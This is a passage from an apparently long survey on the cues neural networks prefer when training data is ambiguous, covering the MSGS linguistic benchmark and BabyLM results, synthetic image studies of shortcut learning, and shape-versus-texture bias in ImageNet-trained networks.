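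A network can also abandon the surface cue without adopting the linguistic one. On the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, the models pretrained on 1 million words eventually rejected title case but never learned to use the verbs. According to Warstadt and colleagues, Jha and colleagues (2020) similarly found that networks trained on sequences of numbers were fairly easy to steer away from shallow rules but harder to steer towards deeper ones.

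### Weak and strong surface cues

The overall results don't show the large differences between the surface cues. Most models preferred the linguistic cue to sentence length, even without inoculation. They strongly preferred title case to the linguistic cues, and tended more weakly to prefer the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a".

RoBERTa base was the only model that usually followed the linguistic cue even when the presence of "the" matched the label perfectly. It also needed much less inoculation to stop relying on title case. On the task with irregular verbs, it switched to the linguistic cue at 0.1% inoculation, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words switched reliably only at 1%.

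In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) later used all 20 ambiguous tasks without inoculation. They fine-tuned each model 20 times on every task, using five random seeds and four learning rates. The table shows BERT's average scores for each cue.

| Surface cue | BERT's score | Linguistic cue | BERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title case | −0.95 | Control construction | −0.36 |
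| First word is "the" | −0.55 | Main verb in "-ing" | −0.19 |
| "The" before "a" | 0.05 | Adjective | −0.17 |
| Contains "the" | 0.28 | Irregular past-tense verb | 0.31 |
| Length | 0.66 | | |

BERT nearly always followed title case and usually ignored length, so its overall average of −0.10 doesn't show that it was indifferent between linguistic and surface cues. The average depends on which surface cues the dataset includes. Without the title-case tasks, it would have been about 0.11.

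Samuel and colleagues also pretrained eight smaller models on about 400 million words of Wikipedia. All eight scored −1.00 on title case and above zero on length. They infer that length is the hardest surface cue for a model to detect. But the scores measure which cue a model follows when two conflict, and Warstadt and colleagues' models did well when length was the only cue. Models may favor title case because it changes almost every word in a sentence, so they can detect it in many places.

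During pretraining, some of the eight models could see a paraphrase of the text they were completing, a stand-in for database lookup. Among the largest models, this appeared to raise the average score from −0.47 to −0.37. However, these models needed a small added component to work without the paraphrases. Adding the same component to the model that had never seen paraphrases raised its score to −0.40, so the paraphrases accounted for little of the improvement.

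### Learning a cue before preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues' main conclusion is that models learn to represent linguistic cues long before they learn to prefer them. After 100 million words of pretraining, their models could learn nearly all the cues in the control tasks. They came to prefer the linguistic cues overall only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, 10 to 300 times as much text. In their view, a model also has to learn during pretraining which cues matter, and this takes far more text than learning to extract the cues.

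They also point out that BERT and ELMo, two of the first pretrained language models to do very well on language-understanding tasks, were trained on similar amounts of text. They suggest that earlier models may have done poorly because they were trained on too little.

The models differed in more than the amount of text they were trained on. RoBERTa base was also trained on news stories and web pages, which might affect its biases differently from encyclopedia articles and books. The models trained on 1 million words had about a third as many parameters as the rest. The models trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words are easier to compare because they were the same size and were trained on the same kinds of text. Their results support a gradual strengthening of the linguistic bias, but the evidence for the final change to an overall linguistic preference comes only from RoBERTa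 base.

Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that four linguistic cues cover only a small part of English grammar. Each cue stands for a broad category, but the task tests only one narrow example of it. They therefore avoid strong conclusions about which linguistic cues RoBERTa prefers.

They also note that RoBERTa base still relies on surface rules in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The intended rule combines grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, so a preference for it may take more text to develop. They do not think more text is the only solution, and hope others will use MSGS to find architectures and training methods that develop a linguistic bias sooner.

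### MSGS in the first BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge provided such a test. It is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter, with limits of 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes the first round, held in 2023. The organizers revealed MSGS only two weeks before the deadline for results, so that participants could not design their models around it.

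The organizers used 11 of the 29 tasks: five controls and six ambiguous tasks without inoculation. The ambiguous tasks paired three linguistic cues (the control construction, the main verb in "-ing" and the adjective) with two surface cues (the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a"). They left out title case, the strongest surface cue, and length, the weakest. They also removed sentences containing words that were rare in the 10-million-word training text, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

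The main MSGS score averaged all 11 tasks, including the five controls. A model that did perfectly on the controls and had no preference on the six ambiguous tasks would score 5/11, or 0.45. With perfect controls, a model would score above zero even if it averaged −0.8 on the ambiguous tasks. The main scores therefore greatly overstate the models' preference for linguistic cues.

| Model | Pretraining text | All 11 tasks | Six ambiguous tasks |
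|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.37 |

The first three models were competition entries, while the organizers tested Llama 2 and RoBERTa base for comparison. Llama 2 was trained on far more text than RoBERTa base but still favoured the surface cues overall, so more training text does not guarantee a preference for linguistic cues. Llama 2 also had a different training objective, predicting the next word instead of filling in hidden ones.

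Two models trained on only 100 million words had positive averages on the ambiguous tasks. Both reused their text unusually heavily in training. ELC-BERT went through it more than 450 times. The Contextualizer was trained on combinations of pieces of text from different contexts, which provided as many training samples as a 4-billion-word collection would. If these scores are reliable, a linguistic preference may depend on the amount of training as well as the amount of distinct text.

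The results for individual pairs of cues were inconsistent, as this table shows.

| Linguistic cue / surface cue | Llama 2 | RoBERTa base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction / contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction / word order | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb / contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb / word order | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
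| Adjective / contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Adjective / word order | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |

Llama 2 and ELC-BERT showed nearly opposite preferences on the main-verb tasks. When "the" competed with the main verb, RoBERTa base followed "the" almost perfectly, though in the 2020 experiment the model had usually preferred linguistic cues to that word. The filtered sentences, different fine-tuning settings, or chance differences between runs might explain the change.

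Some models may also have been unable to learn one of the cues. *Mini Minds* (2023) describes two entries that scored above 0.9 on every control task except the one for the control construction. The BabyLM organizers averaged scores over every task, whereas Warstadt and colleagues had excluded a task when a model failed its control. A low BabyLM score could therefore reflect difficulty learning a linguistic cue as well as a preference for the surface one.

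### Results from repeated runs

Two of the competing teams fine-tuned their models repeatedly and obtained much lower scores. In *Not all layers are equally as important*, Charpentier and Samuel (2023) introduced ELC-BERT, a transformer in which each layer learns how much to use the output of every earlier layer. It won both tracks they entered. In their repeated runs, its MSGS score averaged −0.26, compared with 0.10 on the ambiguous tasks in the official results. The standard deviation was 0.5, so different runs could easily suggest opposite preferences.

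ELC-BERT still scored higher than LTG-BERT, the model it was based on, which averaged −0.42. Charpentier and Samuel found the difference statistically significant. Their modification may have weakened the surface bias, but ELC-BERT's average gives no evidence of a linguistic bias.

Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, found an even larger gap for BootBERT, which learns partly by matching the internal activations of a slowly changing copy of itself. Over 15 runs on each of the six ambiguous tasks (five seeds at each of three learning rates), BootBERT averaged −0.68, compared with −0.22 in the official results. All five models he trained or retested on the 100-million-word text had negative averages.

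Samuel criticized the official evaluation for using the same sentences to choose fine-tuning settings and to report the final score. A team that keeps the settings that do best on the test will tend to report a score that is too high. He also objected that the evaluation ignored variation between runs, which was especially large for MSGS. BootBERT's official scores on the two main-verb tasks were −0.99 and 0.96, and a single run of each would not show whether the difference came from the surface cues or from chance.

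### Later rounds of BabyLM

The second BabyLM Challenge no longer included MSGS. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) lists the text tasks as two sets of grammar tests, a collection of language-understanding tasks and a test of world knowledge. The call for papers, *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), had said the tasks would be largely the same as before, and gave no reason for removing MSGS.

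The Mixed Signals Generalization Set was also missing from the 2025 and 2026 rounds. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) lists the seven fine-tuning tasks in the 2025 evaluation, which cover question answering, inference, paraphrases and what pronouns refer to. The official 2026 tasks, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), include the same seven, along with comparisons to human reading times and to the ages at which children learn words.

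Much of the evaluation now compares the probabilities a model gives to two pieces of text, according to the 2026 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. This requires no fine-tuning, which avoids one source of variation between runs. But it tests whether a model can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, not which of two matching cues it will use when it learns a new task.

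*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) argues that researchers still disagree about how far existing benchmarks measure real knowledge of syntax. Results can depend heavily on the choice of test. In the 2023 results, RoBERTa base preferred the acceptable sentence in 87% of pairs on BLiMP, the main grammar test, but on the six ambiguous MSGS tasks it followed the surface cue more often than the linguistic one.

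## Synthetic images in which shape, colour and texture predict the same label

Two cues rarely agree perfectly in photographs. Most lemons are yellow, but some are green, and each green lemon in a training set is evidence about whether the label follows shape or colour. Nobody knows exactly how often shape, colour and texture coincide in a large collection of photographs. Researchers who generate images with a program can choose how often they coincide, up to 100%.

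In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used synthetic images to study what networks represent as well as how they answer. McCoy and colleagues had already recovered the main auxiliary from the internal representations of networks that put a different word at the front of the question. Hermann and Lampinen relied mainly on this kind of measurement, and compared each trained network with its untrained state.

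### The images and the decoding method

Each image in the Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. The shape is tilted by up to 45 degrees and placed at random. The dataset has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, for a total of 100,000 images. The Navon dataset has only two cues, shape and texture. Each image shows a large letter, which is the shape, made of small copies of a different letter, which is the texture.

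Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50. To find out what a network represented, they froze it and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict the shape, colour or texture from the activations in one of its later layers. A cue's decodability is the accuracy of its decoder. They trained the decoders on images with uncorrelated cues, because otherwise a decoder could have predicted the shape from the colour that always came with it.

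All three cues could be decoded above chance even from untrained networks with random weights, so random filters evidently preserve some information about each cue. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. In the Navon images, decoding from AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified each of the two letters with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

The researchers also trained networks on images in which only one cue predicted the label and the other two varied independently. Training made the predictive cue more decodable, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%, and made the other cues less decodable, though still above chance. Both architectures could therefore learn any of the three cues.

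### The winning cue and the suppressed one

Hermann and Lampinen built ambiguous training sets in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. The table shows which of the two cues was more decodable after training, and in which cases the other became less decodable than in the untrained network.

| Matching cues | More decodable | Where the other cue fell below its untrained level |
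|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the layer after it; ResNet-50's final pooling layer |
| Shape and texture | Shape | AlexNet's last convolutional layer |

The cue that the network relied on less also predicted every training label correctly, yet training made it harder to recover from the network. Hermann and Lampinen call this suppression. A network can end up with less information about a useful cue than it had before training, when its weights were random.

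In each comparison, the trained networks favoured the cue that was easier to decode from the untrained networks, which suggests a way to predict a network's preference before training it, using little compute. But the comparisons covered only shape against colour and shape against texture, not colour against texture, and a random ordering of the three cues would predict both results one time in six.

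In another experiment, one cue always predicted the label and a second agreed with it between 10% and 90% of the time. Training AlexNet suppressed the second cue by about the same amount at most levels of agreement. The cue became slightly more decodable than before training only at 90%. A fairly reliable cue can therefore be no more decodable after training than an irrelevant one.

These measurements don't establish which cue the networks used to answer, since a network may not use everything a decoder can recover. Conversely, a cue with no visible effect on a network's answers may still affect its internal workings. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which each image joined either a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Shah and colleagues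 found that the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, even after large changes to the photograph. The later analysis ranked the components of trained networks by importance and found that the photographs did affect the networks' internal workings.

### An easy cue against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would use an easier cue even when this lowered its accuracy. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from the first 16 digits. The hard cue depended on whether two of the remaining digits differed from each other, which no single linear layer can compute.

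The hard cue matched the label in 90% of cases, while the researchers varied how often the easy cue did from 50% to 100%. When the easy cue matched in 80% of cases, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue. Since each cue matched the label independently, the hard cue alone was right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and the easy cue alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When the two disagreed, the hard cue was therefore right more than twice as often as the easy one.

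Here the researchers measured the network's answers as well as how well each cue could be decoded. To measure the answers, they made one cue at a time uninformative in the test data. Decoders could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network used it. Nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones, so the linear decoders were not simply missing information stored in a nonlinear form.

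The network also learned the easy cue first. When that cue's predictivity was only 65%, the network's use of it rose early in training, then declined as it learned the hard cue. At higher predictivities, the easy cue may have left too little error to drive further learning.

The training set had only 256 examples, and a theory from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, implies that more data could have reversed the result. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

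total cost = L(rule) + N × D(rule)

L(rule) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(rule) is the average number of bits needed to encode a label given the rule. Labels take about 0.72 bits each under a rule that is right 80% of the time and 0.47 bits under one that is right 90% of the time. If the more reliable rule took 100 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total description after about 400 examples.

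On a perfectly ambiguous training set, D is zero for both rules, so the simpler rule keeps its advantage however large N becomes. This is the earlier Bayes' rule argument with simplicity as the prior.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The networks classified each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and could use its shape, an unreliable colour or a watermark drawn from a bank of arbitrary patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched cues in the order the theory predicted. More data can help a network stop relying on colour, which is simple but unreliable. With still more data, memorizing the watermarks becomes worthwhile, and the network may then fail on images with new ones.

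### Testing answers off the diagonal

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) directly tested which cues networks choose in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They call an ambiguous training set "diagonal" because its examples lie on the diagonal of a table with one cue along each side, like the red triangles and blue squares in the opening example. The conflict cases lie off the diagonal.

Their main dataset, DSprites, shows simple shapes on a black background. The researchers added colour, so that colour, shape, scale and orientation could all predict the same three labels. They then scored each network against each cue over every combination of values:

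accuracy for cue k = average probability that the answer matches the label given by cue k

A network that classifies only by colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues, because each of them predicts the same label as colour in a third of the combinations. A network can therefore score 33.3% for shape without using shape at all.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a simple feedforward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each from ten starting points. All three architectures scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer relied on almost nothing else, while the ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Results varied little between runs, unlike those for question formation. When the researchers removed colour from the cues that predicted the label, the networks relied on scale instead.

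The researchers repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, with labels for ethnicity, gender and age. The networks tended to rely most on ethnicity and least on age, but none of the three cues could explain their perfect accuracy on the diagonal images. The researchers suspected that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue, a problem that synthetic images largely avoid.

### How much of parameter space each cue occupies

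Many settings of a network's weights fit a diagonal training set perfectly, some by following colour and others by following shape. Scimeca and colleagues argue that training is more likely to end at a colour solution because colour solutions occupy far more of parameter space, the set of all possible weight settings.

To get a network that followed a cue networks choose less often, the researchers trained it on images with every combination of cues, labelled by that cue. They then moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction, retrained it and checked which cue it followed. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after a large move. Those that started near a shape, scale or orientation solution switched to colour more often the larger the move.

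The researchers also traced paths through parameter space between pairs of solutions, keeping error on the diagonal training set near zero. On the path from the colour solution to the orientation solution, the networks classified images by colour until almost the end.

Finally, they estimated each cue's complexity as the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn it with under 1% training error.

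| Cue | Rank by ResNet-20's preference | Rank by distance before switching | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | More than 273,000 |

Ranking the cues by complexity gives exactly the preference order, but ranking them by distance swaps scale and shape. Distances and paths are also only rough proxies for volume in a space with thousands of dimensions.

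To connect complexity with volume, Scimeca and colleagues cite a result about networks with randomly chosen weights:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that the network computes the function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The bound implies that complex functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. Gradient descent also doesn't sample weights at random, so the bound supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

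### Availability and predictivity varied separately

In all these experiments, the researchers chose cues that differed in many ways at once. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a dataset in which they could change a cue's availability without changing its predictivity. Each example starts with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, whose signs each predict the label with a chosen reliability. The network receives a list of 100 numbers:

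x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are fixed random directions, and a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each cue appears in the input. Doubling a₁ makes the first cue larger but no more reliable.

Even an ideal classifier would rely on both cues to some extent, because the cues are correlated. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the more available cue minus the ideal classifier's. When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when that cue was less predictive.

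Linear networks had relatively little of this bias. Adding just one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. The nonlinear functions were ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and tanh, which compresses large values.

The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square whose colours served as the two cues. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller object's. Size may also help to explain why models rely on colour more than shape, since a single pixel of an object can reveal its colour but not its shape.

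Hermann and colleagues supported these results with a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks. They measured how sensitive a network's output was to a small change in the availability of each cue. In a linear network, the two sensitivities were always equal. In a ReLU network, the difference between them had the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where μ measures how far apart a cue places the two classes, and increases with predictivity. In the synthetic datasets, a predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and 85% corresponds to 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive cue would dominate once it was about 1.24 times as strong in the input.

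The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so very small changes in availability would have almost no effect. The analysis also approximates the ReLU network and assumes that examples of a class lie close together.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call that last assumption risky because examples in real datasets are widely spread. They studied linear networks trained on clusters of examples, most of which shared a misleading cue. If the clusters' centres are at right angles, the size of the network's weight on cluster k is

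π_k m_k / (S + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and S is the average variance within clusters. When S is zero, π_k cancels out and a cluster's frequency has no effect. When S is larger, the weight grows with the cluster's share of the data.

A linear network can therefore favour a misleading cue because the cue is common, so linear networks don't protect against shortcuts in general. This doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues' result, which concerns how strongly a cue appears in each example.

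Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, controlled availability differently, by making the label depend on whether a hidden half of a string's digits contained an odd number of ones. A 4-digit string has 6 possible halves, a 10-digit string has 252, and a 20-digit string has 184,756, so the cue is less available in longer strings. Paren could set the cue's predictivity separately by flipping some of the labels.

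Transformers handled flipped labels better than plain feedforward networks did but handled long strings worse, even when the cue was perfectly predictive. More data steadily helped the feedforward networks, but with a fixed number of training steps it could slow the transformers' learning so much that their final accuracy fell. This complicates Marty and colleagues' prediction that more data favours complex cues. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularization, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

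### Training sets in which texture beats shape

The order that Hermann and Lampinen found does not always hold. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained networks on synthetic images with four shapes and four textures. When texture predicted the shape label very reliably, a small convolutional network followed texture on 87.9% of images where the two cues conflicted and shape on 5.6%. A small vision transformer followed texture on 93.7% and shape on 3.8%.

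Park and colleagues measured the networks' answers, while Hermann and Lampinen measured how well each feature could be decoded. The two groups also drew their textures differently. Either difference could explain why texture dominated in one study and shape in the other. Networks trained on photographs also tend to favour texture, but "texture" covers patterns that differ greatly in how easily a network can detect them.

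In a second experiment, Park and colleagues filled handwritten digits with textures and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They trained only a linear classifier on top of frozen networks, most of them pretrained on other images. The table shows results averaged over ten kinds of input to the classifier.

| Texture matched the digit in training | Followed the digit on conflict images | Followed the texture |
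|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Most of the change came as the share of ambiguous training examples rose from 75% to 100%. At 75%, the classifiers followed the digit slightly more often than the other cue, but at 100% they almost never followed it. The remaining answers matched neither cue.

Johnson and colleagues' pigeons kept using the cue they learned first, even after a second cue became equally informative. Park and colleagues looked for a similar effect in networks by laying artificial textures over small photographs. Networks first trained on images whose textures were unrelated to the label identified the object in 30.5% of conflict images. That fell to 4.7% after one pass through images whose textures strongly predicted the label, and to zero after 48 passes.

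### Representing two cues when both are necessary

A network may represent a cue weakly because the task does not require it or because the cue is hard to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ruled out the first explanation in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to report several independent cues through separate outputs. A network has to learn every cue to do well on this task, so the training set is not ambiguous.

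*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which the easy cue was the value of a single input and the hard cue was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy cue explained over 50% of the variation in its last hidden layer and the hard cue only about 5%.

Learning order accounts for part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard cue first, the gap narrowed, although the easy cue still dominated. The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear cue through several different intermediate steps, which spreads the cue over more patterns of activity. When they trained on the hard cue first and also counted all these patterns, the gap disappeared.

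Training settings also affected which cue had the advantage. Without dropout, every optimizer tested gave the easy cue a large advantage. With moderate dropout, the widely used optimizer Adam eventually gave the hard cue a slight advantage.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained networks to report the colour, shape and texture of an object. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variation, as Hermann and Lampinen's results would suggest. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape explained the most, even though these networks also learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the ResNets had to compare two of the three objects in an image, they represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

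## Shape against texture in networks trained on photographs

Most research on shape and texture uses networks trained on photographs, usually from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. An object shaped like an elephant almost always has an elephant's skin, so shape and texture usually predict the same label. Nobody controls how often the two cues agree, so a network that follows texture when they conflict may have an inductive bias towards texture, or texture may have been the more reliable cue in training.

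Texture predicts ImageNet labels well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions that classify a picture from small patches, without information about how the patches fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct category was among the network's top five predictions for 86.4% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. A network can therefore learn to classify most ImageNet pictures without using the shape of a whole object.

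### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary networks rely more on shape or texture. They began with silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less often than people did. But the networks may have failed only because such pictures look so unlike photographs. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

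They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They chose three texture pictures for each category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and the bottle textures were pictures of many bottles side by side. Combining the two sets gave 1,280 pictures. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so they did not conflict.

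Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The researchers gave the same pictures to four convolutional networks and translated the networks' 1,000 ImageNet categories into the same 16. They scored everyone by the formula

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

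An answer counts as a shape answer if it names the category that supplied the shape, and as a texture answer if it names the category that supplied the texture. The calculation excludes all other answers.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. This is a good control for texture, because the texture pictures contain little else, but a weaker one for shape, because the photographs of objects also show their textures. The silhouettes come closer to showing shape alone, and the networks did poorly on them.

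To find out whether a ResNet-50 could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting set, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicted the label. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category in its top five predictions for 70% of the original photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The pictures used to test this bias were made with a different style-transfer method, so the network had not simply learned their look during training.

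Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture came from the ImageNet photographs, not the network's design. Their result shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to rely on shape, but not which cue it would use if shape and texture were equally reliable.

### Cropping, blurring and the shape inside the network

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained new networks directly on conflict pictures as a control, labelling the pictures by shape in some runs and by texture in others. On large letters made of smaller ones, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data, so neither network had any general difficulty with shape.

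Hermann and colleagues then looked at data augmentation, random changes to the training pictures that give a network more variety. The standard method crops each picture to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop that small can show the elephant's skin but not its outline. When they cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

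They also blurred the training pictures, distorted their colours and added noise, since people see objects in more varied conditions than those in ImageNet. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 as they added the changes one by one. The shape and texture columns give each kind of answer as a share of all conflict pictures.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
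|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

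The network came to classify by shape more than texture without training on any stylized pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 5.5 points, as expected if texture helps to predict their labels. On hand-drawn sketches of the same categories, its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

Other changes mattered less. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention changed its shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. A network trained by SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's advantage over standard training.

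Hermann and colleagues also measured how well shape and texture could be decoded from networks trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier applied to AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. Yet this AlexNet had a shape bias of only 37.5%. For a ResNet-50, the classifier's accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to decode in the final layers of both networks, so part of the preference for texture seems to arise late, after the network has extracted considerable information about shape.

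### Too much texture in the test pictures

Style transfer applies the new texture to the background as well as the object. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) faded the background to white in steps while keeping the texture on the object. It also changed the task to resemble tests that psychologists give children. Each trial had three pictures: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape and one with the anchor's texture. Whichever of the last two the network represented as more similar to the anchor counted as its choice.

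With the original backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape match in 2% of trials. With white backgrounds, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. A vision transformer and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. DINO, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, chose shape almost every time.

However, an untrained ResNet-50 also strongly preferred shape. The objects in the anchor and its shape match were in exactly the same place, so even an untrained network could have matched them by their overlapping pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. The trained networks still chose shape more often than texture, whatever the size of the objects.

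In a third experiment, the researchers combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 unfamiliar textures. When the positions varied, the untrained ResNet-50 was close to chance, and the one trained on ImageNet chose shape more often. ImageNet training therefore made the network more sensitive to shape, even though it produced a preference for texture on the original pictures. Most networks chose shape less often when the objects were larger, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes.

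These choices reflect how similar a network's representations are, so they may not match the labels it would give. But when Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the background experiment with the original classification task, they found a very similar pattern.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, kept the original scoring and the same trained ResNet-50, changing only the test pictures.

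| Test pictures | Shape bias | Pictures labelled by shape or texture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Landscape background | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Wolff and Wolff explain the effect of size by geometry. Halving an object's height and width halves the length of its outline but quarters its area, so a shrinking object loses texture faster than shape.

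They tested this idea about signal strength on synthetic pictures, which let them make the training set fully ambiguous. Each class had two of ten features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, which always appeared together. On conflict pictures, a ResNet-18 tended to follow the feature that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed. After size was taken into account, the network had no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture. This agrees with the earlier experiments on availability, in which networks relied too much on the colour of the larger object.

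A white background is not neutral either. Wolff and Wolff point out that it removes texture but also makes the outline stand out more. No natural amount of each cue would make a picture fair, so a shape bias above or below 50% is meaningful only for the pictures used to measure it. Comparisons on the same pictures are safer, and people chose shape on the original pictures despite the textured backgrounds.

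Geirhos and colleagues had also tested whether their result depended on style transfer, by filling silhouettes with texture and placing them on a white background. People still favoured shape, while the networks' preference for texture weakened. Wolff and Wolff think their own masked pictures give a better comparison, because a filled silhouette loses the contours inside the object, such as the line of a cat's leg against its body.

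### How well people could see the textures

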